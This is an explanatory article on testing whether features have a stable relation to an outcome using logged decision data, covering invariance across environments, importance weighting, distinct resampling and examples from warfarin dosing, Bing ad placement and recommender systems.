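# Finding features with a stable relation to the outcome: invariance across environments and tests by changing the policy

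## Features, actions, rewards and environments

In statistics and machine learning, a feature has an invariant relation to an outcome when the distribution of the outcome, given the feature, is the same in every setting. Researchers look for such features because a decision rule based on them is more likely to work in a hospital, country or year not represented in the data. These features are harder to find when the data are records of past decisions. If a doctor considers a patient's weight when choosing a dose, weight and recovery can be correlated in the records even if they are otherwise unrelated.

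*Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (Thams, Saengkyongam et al., 2021) shows how to test a claim about the data that a different decision rule would have produced. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams et al., 2021) uses such tests to find features whose relation to the outcome stays the same across environments.

### Dosing as a contextual bandit

Warfarin is a blood thinner prescribed to people at risk of blood clots. The right dose depends on a patient's demographic, clinical and genetic characteristics, and the wrong dose can cause serious harm. A contextual bandit is a simple model of this kind of choice. In each round, the decision-maker sees the features of one case (the "context"), picks one action from a fixed list and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the action turned out. Nothing done in one round affects the next case. A policy is a rule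 that gives the probability of each action for given features, and its value is the expected reward when the policy chooses the actions.

The decision-maker learns only the reward of the chosen action. If a patient takes the low dose, nobody sees what the high dose would have done. This is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference. As Bulbulia (2024) explains in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, a tutorial on causal diagrams, nobody can observe the effect of a treatment on a single person, because receiving one treatment rules out the other. We can still estimate the average effect across groups if treatments are assigned at random, since randomization tends to balance everything else between the groups.

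Saengkyongam and colleagues built a dosing problem of this kind from records that 21 research groups on four continents had collected from 5,700 warfarin patients. The actions are a low, a medium and a high dose. The reward is higher the closer the typical dose in the chosen band is to the patient's optimal dose. The records include that optimal dose, so the researchers could calculate the reward for all three actions. They withheld the optimal dose from the learning algorithm, which was trained only on each patient's features, the dose that some policy chose, and the reward for that dose.

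In *Optimizing Warfarin Dosing Using Contextual Bandit*, Huang, Downs and Rahmani (2024) argued for learning a dosing policy entirely from records of earlier policies, because experimenting with doses on patients is risky and records of past treatment are plentiful. Such records are called logged data, and the policy that chose the actions in them is the logging policy. Each row of the log holds the features, the action, the reward and, ideally, the probability that the logging policy would take each action for a patient with those features. Analysts use these probabilities to reweight the rows so that they resemble data from a policy that nobody ran. If the probabilities weren't recorded, analysts have to estimate them from the log.

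In the warfarin problem, Saengkyongam and colleagues built the logging policy from a regression of the optimal dose on body mass index, so heavier and lighter patients tend to get different doses. Body mass index may therefore correlate with the reward in the log because it helped to pick the dose, because it affects how patients respond to warfarin, or both. The correlation alone is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

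### Environments and hidden variables

An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital or a country. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the examples of data from ten countries and economic data split into blocks of consecutive time points. In both cases, a prediction should also work in environments that are not in the data, such as other countries or next year's economy.

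The analyst does not need to know what makes the environments differ. The method in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) only requires the data to be grouped into blocks, and its guarantee against false causal findings holds even if the grouping is wrong. For example, the warfarin records do not list the continent, so Saengkyongam and colleagues roughly approximated it by sorting the 21 research groups into four clusters by the racial make-up of their patients.

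If everything could change between environments, nothing learned in one hospital would carry over to the next. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore allow an environment to change the features and the hidden variables (unrecorded quantities that affect the reward or the features), but require the mechanism that turns features, hidden variables and action into a reward to stay fixed. For example, a new hospital can have older patients or different laboratory equipment, but its patients must respond to a given dose as patients elsewhere do when age, genes and everything else that matters are the same.

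Even under this limit, the relation between the reward and the *recorded* features can shift. Suppose a gene that nobody has tested for affects how patients respond to the drug, and a routine blood reading tracks that gene. If the reading tracks the gene closely in one hospital and poorly in another, the same reading will go with different results in the two places, although the gene has the same effect in both. The set-up also assumes that the logging policy used only recorded features. A doctor who raised the dose because a patient looked unwell, without recording it, would violate that assumption. Saengkyongam and colleagues leave this case to separate research.

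The expectation that a causal mechanism stays the same when its surroundings change comes from econometrics, where Trygve Haavelmo and others discussed it in the 1940s as "autonomy". Bühlmann credits Haavelmo with observing that causation implies invariance, and says that nobody explored the reverse, inferring causes from invariance in data, until Peters and colleagues did. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) cautions that a relation is invariant only with respect to some set of changes, and that economists have long debated whether a relation can remain invariant under a change of policy when people adapt their behaviour to the new policy.

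### Causal graphs, open paths and colliders

In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first variable directly affects the second. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting node. The graph for the hospital story has five nodes. An arrow runs from *hospital* to *reading*, because equipment differs between hospitals, and another runs from *gene* to *reading*. The doctor uses the reading to choose the dose, so an arrow runs from *reading* to *dose*. *Dose* and *gene* each have an arrow to *reward*.

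We use the drawing to work out which variables carry information about which others. Two variables are independent if knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if, among cases with the same value of the third, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Conditioning on the third variable means looking only within such cases.

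A path is any sequence of arrows that joins two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. An open path can carry dependence between its two ends and a blocked path cannot. What decides the matter is the pattern of arrows at each node along the way:

- In a chain, such as *reading → dose → reward*, the path is open. Conditioning on the middle node blocks it.
- In a fork, such as *reading ← gene → reward*, the path is also open, and conditioning on the middle node again blocks it. Here the gene is hidden, so no analyst can do that.
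- A collider is a node with two arrows of the path pointing into it, like the reading in *hospital → reading ← gene*. The path is blocked as it stands. Conditioning on the collider, or on any descendant of it (a node that one can reach from it by following arrows forwards), opens the path.

Conditioning on a collider can make its independent causes related. Suppose a patient's reading is the sum of a contribution from the gene and an error from the hospital's device, and the hospital a patient attends is unrelated to the patient's genes. If the reading is 7 and the device reads 2 too high, the gene contributed 5; if the device reads 3 too low, the gene contributed 10. Hospital and gene are therefore related among patients with the same reading. Conditioning on the dose has a similar but weaker effect, because the doctor chose the dose from the reading, so the dose gives some information about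 the reading.

If a set of variables blocks every path between two nodes, the nodes are conditionally independent given that set in any data the graph correctly describes. Inferring blocked paths from conditional independence requires a further assumption, faithfulness, which rules out conditional independences that the graph does not imply. Without faithfulness, the effects along two open paths could cancel exactly, leaving no dependence in the data. In linear models, exact cancellation requires a precise relation among the coefficients, which has probability zero if they are drawn from a continuous distribution. But effects that nearly cancel can still leave a dependence too weak for a test to detect in a sample of ordinary size.

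### Level, power and p-values

An analyst has to judge from a finite sample whether two variables are independent, or whether a relation is the same in two hospitals. A hypothesis test starts from a claim about the source of the data, called the null hypothesis, and computes a number that measures how far the data are from what we would expect if the hypothesis were true. The p-value is the probability of getting a number at least that large if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation hold. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a cut-off, often 0.05, chosen before seeing the data.

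A test has level 0.05 if it rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time under every distribution that satisfies the hypothesis. Its power is the rate at which it rejects a false null hypothesis. Thams and colleagues think that guaranteeing the level at a given sample size is often too strict a requirement in practice. Their main results concern the asymptotic level, which bounds the rate of false rejections in the limit as the sample grows.

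A large p-value does not show that the null hypothesis is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists the belief that it does among the common misreadings of tests, since the same data might be just as unsurprising under many other hypotheses. The standard tests take stability as the null hypothesis, so this matters more than usual for stable features. A feature may pass because it is stable, or because the hospitals sent in too few records, or resemble one another too closely, for the test to have much power.

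### Two questions about a feature

When a feature is associated with the reward in a log, we can ask whether it is related to the reward apart from its use in choosing the action, and whether its association with the reward holds in other environments. The answer to either question can be yes while the answer to the other is no.

The blood reading that tracks an unrecorded gene carries information about the reward that does not come from the doctors' use of it. If the doctors ignored the reading and gave everyone the same dose, patients with high readings would still fare differently from patients with low ones, because the gene affects the response, even if the reading itself causes nothing. But if a second hospital uses a different assay, in which carriers of the gene score low instead of high, the relation between reading and reward reverses there.

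For the opposite case, suppose every hospital in a region starts weekend admissions on a low dose, which works less well, because fewer staff are on duty to watch for bleeding. Suppose also that the day of admission makes no other difference and that the hospitals treat similar patients. Weekend patients then do worse by the same margin everywhere. The relation between weekend admission and outcome is stable across these hospitals, but it exists only because of how the doctors chose the dose, and it would disappear at a hospital that dropped the rule. A claim that a relation is stable is therefore incomplete without specifying the policy that chooses the actions. The definition of an invariant set of features, the central object of *Invariant Policy Learning*, includes such a condition.

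### A running example

Both questions are easier to examine in a model small enough to solve by hand. The model below is the first example from Saengkyongam and colleagues, with its free coefficients set to fixed values. It has two features, X1 and X2, one hidden variable, U, and two actions, 0 and 1.

- U is standard normal: its mean is 0 and its variance is 1.
- X1 = gU + noise, where the number g depends on the environment.
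- X2 = noise.
- Under action 0, the reward is X2 + U + noise.
- Under action 1, the reward is −(X2 + U) + noise.

Each "noise" is a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of the others and of U. In the original version, the mean of X2 also depends on the environment. Here X2 has the same distribution in every environment, and only g changes.

In the hospital story, U is the gene, X1 is the blood reading, X2 is a recorded trait unrelated to the gene, and the actions are two doses. Action 0 is the better choice when X2 + U is positive, and action 1 when it is negative. The decision-maker sees X2 but not U, and X1 is the only clue to U. A high X1 suggests a high U where g is 1, a low U where g is −1, and nothing about U where g is 0. Saengkyongam and colleagues use environments with g = 1 and g = −1 to show that a policy that learned in the first to choose action 0 when X1 is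 positive does harm in the second.

The graph is the hospital graph with one node added. X2 has an arrow to the reward and, if the logging policy uses it, an arrow to the action. Two paths that don't go through X2 connect the environment to the reward. One is the chain *environment → X1 → action → reward*, which is open whenever the logging policy uses X1. The other, *environment → X1 ← U → reward*, is blocked because X1 is a collider on it. Conditioning on X1 blocks the chain and opens the path through U.

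## Asking whether a feature matters beyond the choice of action

A feature such as body mass index in the warfarin log may be related to the reward only because the logging policy used it to choose actions. To check for any other connection, Thams and colleagues ask what the data would look like under a test policy, a hypothetical rule that chooses actions without using the feature. Any dependence between the feature and the reward that remains under this policy must come from something other than the choice of action.

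The null hypothesis is that, under the test policy, the reward is independent of the feature given the other features that the test policy uses. Conditioning on these other features matters when features are correlated. Suppose the test policy ignores weight but still uses age, and older patients tend to be lighter. Weight is then correlated with the dose, and so with the reward, because the dose depends on age. Comparing patients of the same age removes this correlation.

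If the test policy is a coin flip, which uses no features, an analyst can check whether weight and recovery are independent without holding anything fixed. But age may also affect recovery directly, and then weight and recovery will be related under the coin flip too. To find out whether weight helps predict recovery once age is known, the analyst has to hold age fixed under either policy.

### A worked example

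Let Z be a feature with two values, 0 and 1. The logging policy takes action 1 with probability 0.8 when Z = 1 and with probability 0.2 when Z = 0. The treatment succeeds with probability 0.7 under action 1 and 0.3 under action 0, whatever the value of Z. In a large log, the success rates are:

- for Z = 1: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62
- for Z = 0: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

Z predicts success well in this log only because the policy used it to choose actions. If the policy had chosen actions by coin flip, the success rate would have been 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50 for both groups.

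Now suppose Z = 1 also raises the probability of success by 0.10 under either action. The gap in the log grows, and a gap of 0.10 remains when the action is chosen by coin flip.

| | Log, Z = 1 | Log, Z = 0 | Coin flip, Z = 1 | Coin flip, Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z affects only the action | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z also adds 0.1 to success | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

We can work out the coin-flip rates from the log alone. In the first version of the example, about 800 of every 1,000 patients with Z = 1 received action 1, with 560 successes, and 200 received action 0, with 60 successes. A coin flip would have sent about 500 patients to each action. So we weight each patient on action 1 by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each patient on action 0 by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. This gives a weighted total of 350 + 150 = 500 successes among 1,000 patients, a rate of 0.50.

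The factors 0.625 and 2.5 are importance weights, each equal to the probability of the recorded action under the test policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. Weighted averages are enough to compare success rates. To test independence more generally, Thams and colleagues use the weights to draw a smaller sample that resembles data from the test policy, and apply an ordinary independence test to it.

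### Why comparing patients on the same action can mislead

Comparing patients who received the same action works in the first version of the example, since the success rate on action 1 is 0.7 for both values of Z. It stops working if the action also depends on a second feature, W, that affects the reward. The action is then a collider between Z and W, so looking only at patients with the same action makes Z and W related.

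Suppose W also takes the values 0 and 1 with equal probability, independently of Z. The logging policy takes action 1 with probability 0.8 if Z or W equals 1, and with probability 0.2 if both are 0. The probability of success is the same as before, plus 0.2 when W = 1. Z again affects only the action.

Among patients on action 1 with Z = 1, half have W = 1. Among those on action 1 with Z = 0, 80% have W = 1, because W was usually the reason they got that action. The success rates are therefore 0.80 for Z = 1 and 0.86 for Z = 0, so Z looks harmful. On action 0 the rates are 0.40 and 0.34, so Z looks helpful. When a coin flip chooses the action, the overall success rate is 0.60 for both values of Z.

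The same problem arises in medical research when investigators adjust for a step between a treatment and its outcome. Greenland and Robins (2009) explain in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* that this adjustment can bias the results, even in a randomized trial, if other factors affect both the intermediate step and the outcome. In the example, the action is the intermediate step between Z and the reward, and W affects both the action and the reward.

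As W is in the log, the analyst can repair the comparison by holding both the action and W fixed. But there are cases where no choice of recorded variables works. Take the hospital graph from the previous section, with its hidden gene, and put the patient's age in place of the hospital. We want to know whether age is connected with the reward in any way other than through the reading and the dose. The analyst has these options:

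- Hold nothing fixed. The chain *age → reading → dose → reward* is open.
- Hold the reading fixed, with or without the dose. This opens the path *age → reading ← gene → reward*.
- Hold only the dose fixed. The dose is a descendant of the reading, so the same path through the gene opens.

In each case, age and reward can be dependent even though age has no other connection with the reward. A test policy that ignores the reading removes the arrow from reading to dose. Age and reward are then independent unless something else connects them. Statisticians call this a dormant independence because it appears only after a change to the system.

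Thams and colleagues simulated data with this structure and used the data to estimate the conditional probabilities needed for the weights. Their test could detect the extra arrow, and its power rose with the sample size. More specialized methods had more power for binary data and for linear models with normal noise. For nonlinear data, they knew of no other test that could detect the arrow.

### Interpreting the result

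If the test rejects and its assumptions hold, we have evidence that the feature and the reward are dependent in a way that the policy's use of the feature doesn't explain. The feature may still have no direct effect on the reward, because a hidden common cause of both can produce the same dependence.

In the running example, X1 is a reading that tracks the hidden variable U and has no effect of its own on the reward. Let g = 1, and let the test policy always take action 0, so that the reward is X2 + U + noise. Patients whose X1 is one unit higher then have a reward half a unit higher on average, because X1 is informative about U. With a large enough sample, the test would correctly reject. But recalibrating the device to read one unit higher would not increase any patient's reward.

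A decision-maker who stays in the same hospital can use X1 to choose better actions without knowing whether it causes the reward. But someone who wants to improve the reward by changing X1 needs to know that it is a cause. Randomizing X1 itself would show whether it is, since a randomized feature has no hidden common cause with the reward.

A failure to reject is harder to interpret. In the second version of the worked example, the coin-flip success rates are 0.60 and 0.50. To detect that gap with 80% power at level 0.05, a standard comparison of two proportions needs roughly 390 patients with each value of Z, even if the data come from the coin-flip policy. For rates of 0.52 and 0.50, it needs nearly 10,000 in each group. A test on reweighted or resampled data generally needs an even larger log, because some cases contribute little.

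The choice of independence test also affects which features are detected. Thams and colleagues simulated a quantity that affected an outcome both directly and through an intermediate variable. When the direct effect was quadratic, tests based on correlation had little or no power, while a more flexible test detected the effect more often as it grew stronger. A test of averages can also miss a feature whose effects for different actions cancel out under the test policy.

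### What the test requires

The test needs accurate probabilities for the logging policy's actions, and small errors in them can badly distort the result. In the first version of the worked example, suppose the analyst believes that the probabilities of action 1 were 0.7 and 0.3, when they were 0.8 and 0.2. The reweighted success rates are then about 0.55 and 0.45. That gap is about as large as a real effect of 0.1 would produce.

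The log also needs overlap, meaning that the logging policy must give positive probability to every action that the test policy may take. If every patient with Z = 1 got action 1 and every other patient got action 0, the success rates in the log would be 0.7 and 0.3, and nobody could tell whether the action or Z caused the difference. Reweighting can't fix this, because the log has no cases of the other combinations. A logging policy that gives every action a fixed minimum probability for every patient avoids this problem, though a very low minimum still leads to large weights and unreliable results.

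Finally, there must be no hidden variable that influenced both the action and the reward. The usual formal version, stated in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), is that the rewards a case would have under each action must be independent of the action it received, given the recorded features.

Suppose that half of the patients are physically fit and that no one records this. Fitness is independent of Z and adds 0.2 to the probability of success. For patients with Z = 1, doctors give action 1 to everyone who is fit and to 60% of the others. For patients with Z = 0, they give it to 20% regardless of fitness. The probabilities of action 1 given Z are still 0.8 and 0.2, so the log looks much as before. But reweighting gives success rates of 0.56 for Z = 1 and 0.60 for Z = 0, although a real coin flip would have given 0.60 for both. With enough data the test would falsely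 reject, and the analyst could not tell from the log.

### Advertisement placement at Bing

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes these difficulties in the system that places ads on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. For each search, the system estimates how likely the user is to click on each ad, then combines these estimates with the advertisers' bids to decide which ads go in the prominent "mainline" positions and which go in the sidebar. The click estimates are features that the policy uses, and the layout of the ads is the action.

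The researchers tested whether the estimate for the top ad helped predict clicks on the second ad. They compared 2,000 pages on which the top ad had a low estimate with 2,000 on which it had a high one. Users clicked on the second ad on 6.2% of the pages with a low estimate and 7.5% of those with a high one, which suggests that the second ad gets more clicks when the top ad is popular. But the direction reversed when the researchers split the pages by the second ad's own estimate. Between pages with a low and a high estimate for the top ad, the second ad's click rate fell from 5.1% to 4.8% where its own estimate was low, and from 18.1% to 15.6% where it was high.

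Bottou and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the user's intention, which the system cannot observe. People who are looking for something to buy click more on all ads, and their searches also lead to higher estimates for all ads. The figures are better as an illustration than as a finding, because the first comparison is between 124 clicks and 149, and none of the three differences would be statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Bottou and colleagues also warn that other unknown variables might reverse the conclusion again.

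To fix this, they added randomness to the policy and reweighted the results. An ad has to reach a minimum score, the reserve, to appear in the mainline. For five weeks, on a share of Bing's traffic, the system multiplied the mainline reserves for each page by a random number with mean 1, which fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. This produced data on 22 million pages. The researchers then estimated what the number of ads, clicks and revenue per page would have been with higher or lower reserves. The weights depended only on the probabilities of the random multiplier, so the researchers didn't have to model how users decide to click.

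The researchers had also run a second group of pages with reserves about 18% lower, so they could check one of these estimates directly. The measurements agreed closely with the predictions. The randomization slightly increased the number of mainline ads but made no significant difference to clicks or revenue. As expected from the overlap requirement, the estimates became much less certain for reserves outside the range the random multiplier covered. The estimates also don't account for how users and advertisers would react to a lasting change, for instance if advertisers adjusted their bids.

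Weighting was sufficient for this experiment because it estimated averages. Thams and colleagues extend the approach to hypotheses that cannot be expressed as an average over single cases, such as the hypothesis that a feature and a reward are independent.

### Recommender systems

*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes how a recommender system's past recommendations affect what users do, and therefore what goes into the log, and how models trained on that log tend to recommend similar items again.

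Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo show in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) how ordinary engineering decisions can create misleading dependence. For example, a team first trains a model that predicts clicks from one feature and the recommended item. Later the team adds a second feature, and the new policy uses both. The team then decides that the second feature isn't worth the trouble and retrains the original model on the latest log. But the policy that produced that log used the second feature, which also affects clicks. The model therefore attributes some clicks to the item when they were due to the kind of user who saw it.

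In a simulation with ten possible recommendations and 400,000 samples, the click rate fell on the day the team deployed this model. It recovered the next day because the system was learning from a policy that ignored the second feature. The problem lasted longer in a simulated trial that ran the old and new models side by side and trained both on their combined data. Training each model only on its own data solved the problem but left each with a smaller sample.

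A good enough model can avoid such errors without a change of policy. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) studies models that separate an item's relevance from the effect of its position on the screen. It proves that the logging policy does not bias these models if the model can represent the true click probabilities and the data are rich enough to determine its parameters. In the paper's simulations, when a model was wrong, for example because it lacked features the policy had used, the bias grew as the logging policy became less random. So holding recorded variables fixed can be enough if the analyst has the right variables and the right model.

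Papers disagree about how often hidden variables are a problem here. Merkov and colleagues argue that a recommender system has access to everything that went into its recommendations, so confounding comes from ignoring recorded features and can in principle be avoided. *PUID* (2026), which proposes a method for handling hidden confounding, describes it as widespread in practice. One difference is that users also make choices the system does not control, such as whether to rate a film, which often depends on how much they liked it.

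Large advertising systems can also fail the other requirements. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports that auctions, filters and business rules all affect which ad a user sees, and that the probabilities of the resulting actions are typically neither logged nor well defined. Some ranking systems also choose without any randomness, so there is no overlap in the usual sense. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) proposes using the randomness in users' clicks instead. This works only if users had some chance of clicking on the relevant items under the old ranking, and if the reward from an item does not depend on the other items in the list.

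Malmir and colleagues instead train a model to predict clicks, giving more weight to logged cases that resemble the choices the candidate policies would make. They also estimate what share of a new policy's choices the log barely covers. If that share is large, they recommend a live trial.

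## Resampling logged data to mimic a different policy

Thams and colleagues draw a smaller dataset from the log to test hypotheses that cannot be tested with weighted averages. Their method works with any existing test, but their guarantees hold only when the smaller dataset is much smaller than the log.

### What the weights leave out

The probability of a logged record is the probability of the features, times the probability of the action given the features, times the probability of the reward given both. A new policy changes only the second factor. If we divide a record's probability under the test policy by its probability under the logging policy, the other two factors cancel, leaving only the importance weight. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know how common each kind of patient is or how patients respond to a dose. The probabilities of hidden variables that affect the reward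 but not the choice of action cancel too. The weights average 1 under the logging policy, and the test policy would produce records with weights above 1 more often than the logging policy does.

### From weights to a test

Many test statistics are not averages over single records. The Mann–Whitney test, for example, compares two groups by taking every pair with one member from each and counting how often the member from the first group has the larger value. Flexible independence tests also compare records in pairs. An analyst could try to weight the pairs, but would then have to work out how the weighted statistic varies by chance for each new test.

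The procedure of Thams and colleagues avoids this:

1. Compute the importance weight of each of the n records in the log.
2. Draw m different records, so that the probability of each possible draw is proportional to the product of its weights.
3. Apply an ordinary test to the m records, as if the test policy had collected them.

One of their simulations compares a random forest with logistic regression by the area under the curve, which depends on how a classifier ranks cases against one another and so isn't an average over single cases. The shift is in the features rather than in a policy, but the method is the same. The random forest did at least as well as logistic regression on the original kind of data, but worse on the new kind. With a test set of 1,000 cases of the original kind, the resampling test correctly favoured logistic regression in 87% of 500 runs. Without resampling, the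 same test favoured it in every run on real data of the new kind and in none on the original data.

A simple way to carry out the second step is to draw m records with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and start again if any record appears twice. This differs slightly from ordinary weighted sampling without replacement, which removes each record after drawing it and rescales the remaining weights. Suppose we draw two of three records with weights 1, 1 and 2. Under the first scheme, each pair's probability is proportional to the product of its weights. The products are 1, 2 and 2, so the two records with weight 1 are drawn together with probability 1/5. Under ordinary sampling without replacement, that probability is 1/6. Thams and colleagues chose the first scheme because it is easier to analyse. They expect the ordinary one to give similar results in practice,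 and their software switches to it when too many draws contain repeats.

The resampled records must be distinct because repeats can invalidate a test. A test that assumes independent records counts each copy as new evidence. In an extreme case, the test's hypothesis is that no single value has positive probability. Under that hypothesis exact ties never occur, so one repeated record makes the test reject.

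The draw is random, so two analysts with the same log and the same settings can get different p-values.

### How large the draw can be

Suppose the analyst has a test that would work on real data from the test policy. The main theorem of Thams and colleagues states that, as the log grows, the probability of rejection on the resampled records approaches the same limit as on real ones, under two conditions:

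- m grows without limit, but more slowly than the square root of n.
- The mean squared weight under the logging policy is finite.

This holds whether the null hypothesis is true or false, so the procedure has the same asymptotic level and power as the test. But a test on m records has only the power m records allow. For a log of 10,000 records, the square root is 100.

With a finite list of actions, the second condition holds if the logging policy gives every action at least some fixed positive probability. It can fail for continuous doses if the test policy often chooses doses that are very rare in the log.

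The square root comes from how often two draws share records. Two random sets of m records from a log of n share m²/n records on average, which reaches one when m = √n. For n = 10,000, two sets of 100 share one record on average, while two sets of 10 hardly ever share any. When the possible draws overlap little, the oddities of individual records average out, but when they overlap a lot, the same few heavily weighted records can dominate many of them.

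We can put a number on this. The proof considers the product of the weights in a draw, averaged over all possible draws. This average has expected value 1, and the closer it stays to 1, the more the test behaves as it would on real data. Let M be the mean squared weight. For two draws that share k records, the expected product of all their weights is M to the power k, because each shared weight appears twice and the others average 1. The variance V of the average is therefore the mean of M^k − 1 over random pairs of draws. As k roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean m²/n, we get

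V ≈ exp((m²/n)(M − 1)) − 1

which goes to zero when m grows more slowly than the square root of n.

In general, no other resampling scheme can beat this rate. Thams and colleagues prove this with an example in which very large values are more common under the target distribution than in the log. The test rejects if the largest value in the sample falls below a threshold that rises with m. A sample of size m from the target distribution nearly always contains a value above the threshold. If m grows faster than the square root of n, a log of n records eventually almost never contains one. Neither does any sample drawn from that log, so the test rejects a true hypothesis almost every time.

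This example relies on weights that are occasionally enormous. If higher powers of the weights also have finite means, the same construction rules out only larger draws. For instance, if the cubed weights have a finite mean, it rules out draws that grow faster than n to the power 2/3. Thams and colleagues suspect that, with further restrictions on the weights or the test, any draw size m that grows more slowly than n would work, but they haven't proved it.

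### A bound for a log of a given size

For a finite log, Thams and colleagues bound the rate of false rejections. If the test has level α on real data, then for any δ between 0 and 1 the rate is at most

α/(1 − δ) + V/(V + δ²)

and the analyst can use the δ that makes this smallest. The first term covers logs in which the average product of weights is at least 1 − δ, and the second bounds the probability that it is lower.

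In the example with the two-valued feature Z, the weights for a coin-flip test policy are 0.625 for 80% of records and 2.5 for the other 20%. The mean squared weight is therefore 0.8 × 0.390625 + 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.5625. With 10,000 records and a test at level 0.05, the bound is:

| Records drawn (m) | Average number shared by two draws | V | Bound on false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.0014 | 9% |
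| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0056 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.023 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 40% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.75 | 77% |

The bound is always above 5% here, so an analyst who wants to guarantee 5% has to run the test at a stricter level. At level 0.01, the bound stays below 5% for draws of up to 12 records, which is too few to detect most effects. To keep the 12% bound while drawing 100 records, the analyst would need a log of a million records.

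The true error rate is usually much lower, because the bound has to hold for every possible test, including ones designed to fail. In the Z example, a coin flip would give half the patients with each value of Z the action that the logging policy rarely gave them. In a draw of 100, about 49.5% of them get it. This difference changes the success rates by a fraction of a percentage point, so an ordinary comparison of the two groups would falsely reject about 5% of the time, not 77%.

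### Choosing a larger draw

Because the bound is so cautious, Thams and colleagues also propose choosing m by checking the drawn records. The analyst knows how the test policy would choose actions, so a goodness-of-fit test can check whether the actions in a sample follow that policy. The analyst starts with a small m, draws several samples, and averages the p-values from their tests. The analyst repeats this with larger values of m until the average falls below a cut-off, then uses the largest m that passed.

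The check works because a large draw uses up the suitable records. The log in the Z example has about 2,000 patients who got the rarer action for their value of Z. Each of them has four times the weight of the others, but the procedure can draw each only once. In a draw of 1,000, about 45% of patients would have received the rarer action, instead of the 50% expected from a coin flip. The success rates would then be about 0.52 for Z = 1 and 0.48 for Z = 0, although Z has no effect of its own. A goodness-of-fit test on 1,000 records would usually detect the imbalance.

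Choosing m by this rule gives up the guarantee. A flawed draw can pass because the goodness-of-fit test lacks the power to detect the flaw. The cut-off treats the p-values from different draws as independent, although all the draws come from the same log. Using the same log to choose m and to run the final test can also distort the error rate. Splitting the log would avoid this, but Thams and colleagues use all of it for both steps because they saw little effect on the error rate in their simulations. However, the rule produced too many false rejections for small samples in one of their tests of dormant independence, in a linear model with normal noise.

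### When the logging policy has to be estimated

If the log doesn't include the action probabilities, the analyst can estimate them from one part of the log and resample from the other. The theorem still holds if the estimates are accurate enough, but they must be very accurate because the errors multiply. If the weights for one kind of record are 1% too high, a draw with 50 such records is about 64% too likely relative to a draw with none, since 1.01^50 ≈ 1.64. The relative error therefore has to be small compared with 1/m for every combination of features and action. If the estimates improve slowly as the log grows, m has to grow slowly too.

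Thams and colleagues regard the split as a device for the proof, and in practice they use the whole log for both steps. They would also prefer a condition on the absolute error of the weights, which is more natural than one on the relative error.

### Rejection sampling

When no weight can exceed a known limit, a simpler method is to keep each logged record with probability equal to its weight divided by the limit. The kept records are independent and have exactly the distribution that the test policy would have produced. A test that has level 0.05 on real data from that policy therefore also has level 0.05 on the kept records, at any sample size.

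In the Z example, the largest weight is 2.5. The analyst keeps every patient who got the rarer action and a quarter of the others. Of 1,000 patients with Z = 1, this keeps all 200 on action 0 and about 200 of the 800 on action 1, so the actions are split evenly, as if a coin flip had chosen them. About 4,000 of the 10,000 records remain.

If Z adds 0.1 to the probability of success, a standard comparison of the two groups detects the effect about 17% of the time with a draw of 100 records, and almost always with the 4,000 records that rejection sampling keeps. An analyst with a short list of actions and a well-randomized logging policy should therefore try rejection sampling first.

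Distinct resampling is for cases where rejection sampling fails. Rejection sampling needs an upper limit on the weights, and with continuous doses there may not be one. Even when there is a limit, the share of records kept is 1 divided by that limit, so if one rare kind of record could have a weight of 1,000, only about 10 of 10,000 records would be kept. The guarantees for distinct resampling depend on the mean squared weight, which may still be moderate in such a case.

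### Simulations with growing draws and new policies

Thams and colleagues checked the square-root condition on simulated logs of 10,000 records. In each record, a continuous dose is set to a feature X plus noise, and the outcome is the dose plus θX plus noise. The test policy chooses the dose at random without using X. They then tested whether X and the outcome were correlated in the resampled data, both for θ = 0, where the test should reject 5% of the time, and for θ = 0.4, where it should reject as often as possible.

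For small draws and θ = 0, the test rejected in about 5% of cases. The rate stayed near 5% when m was moderately above 100, but eventually rose as m grew further. The goodness-of-fit rule chose a larger m than the finite-sample bound did, which gave the test more power while keeping its level roughly correct.

A second version of the experiment kept m at 100 and gave the test policy an increasingly wide range of doses. The mean squared weight is finite only if the standard deviation of these doses is below the square root of 6, or about 2.45. Power fell as the standard deviation approached this limit, and beyond it the rate of false rejections eventually moved away from 5%.

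Three further experiments used a contextual bandit with three features, four actions and logs of 30,000 records. The logging policy chose actions at random. Each test used a sample of about 173 records, the square root of 30,000, and the researchers repeated each experiment 500 times.

- In the first, they tested whether the mean reward under a new policy was above zero. The test had the correct level when the new policy was the same as the logging policy, where the mean reward is zero, and it rejected more often as the new policy favoured better actions.
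- In the second, they compared the rewards of the same new policies with those of the logging policy. The Mann–Whitney test and a kernel test, which looks for any difference between two distributions, both detected the change. The Mann–Whitney test had more power.
- In the third, the new policies changed the variance of the reward but not its mean. The kernel test detected this and the Mann–Whitney test did not.

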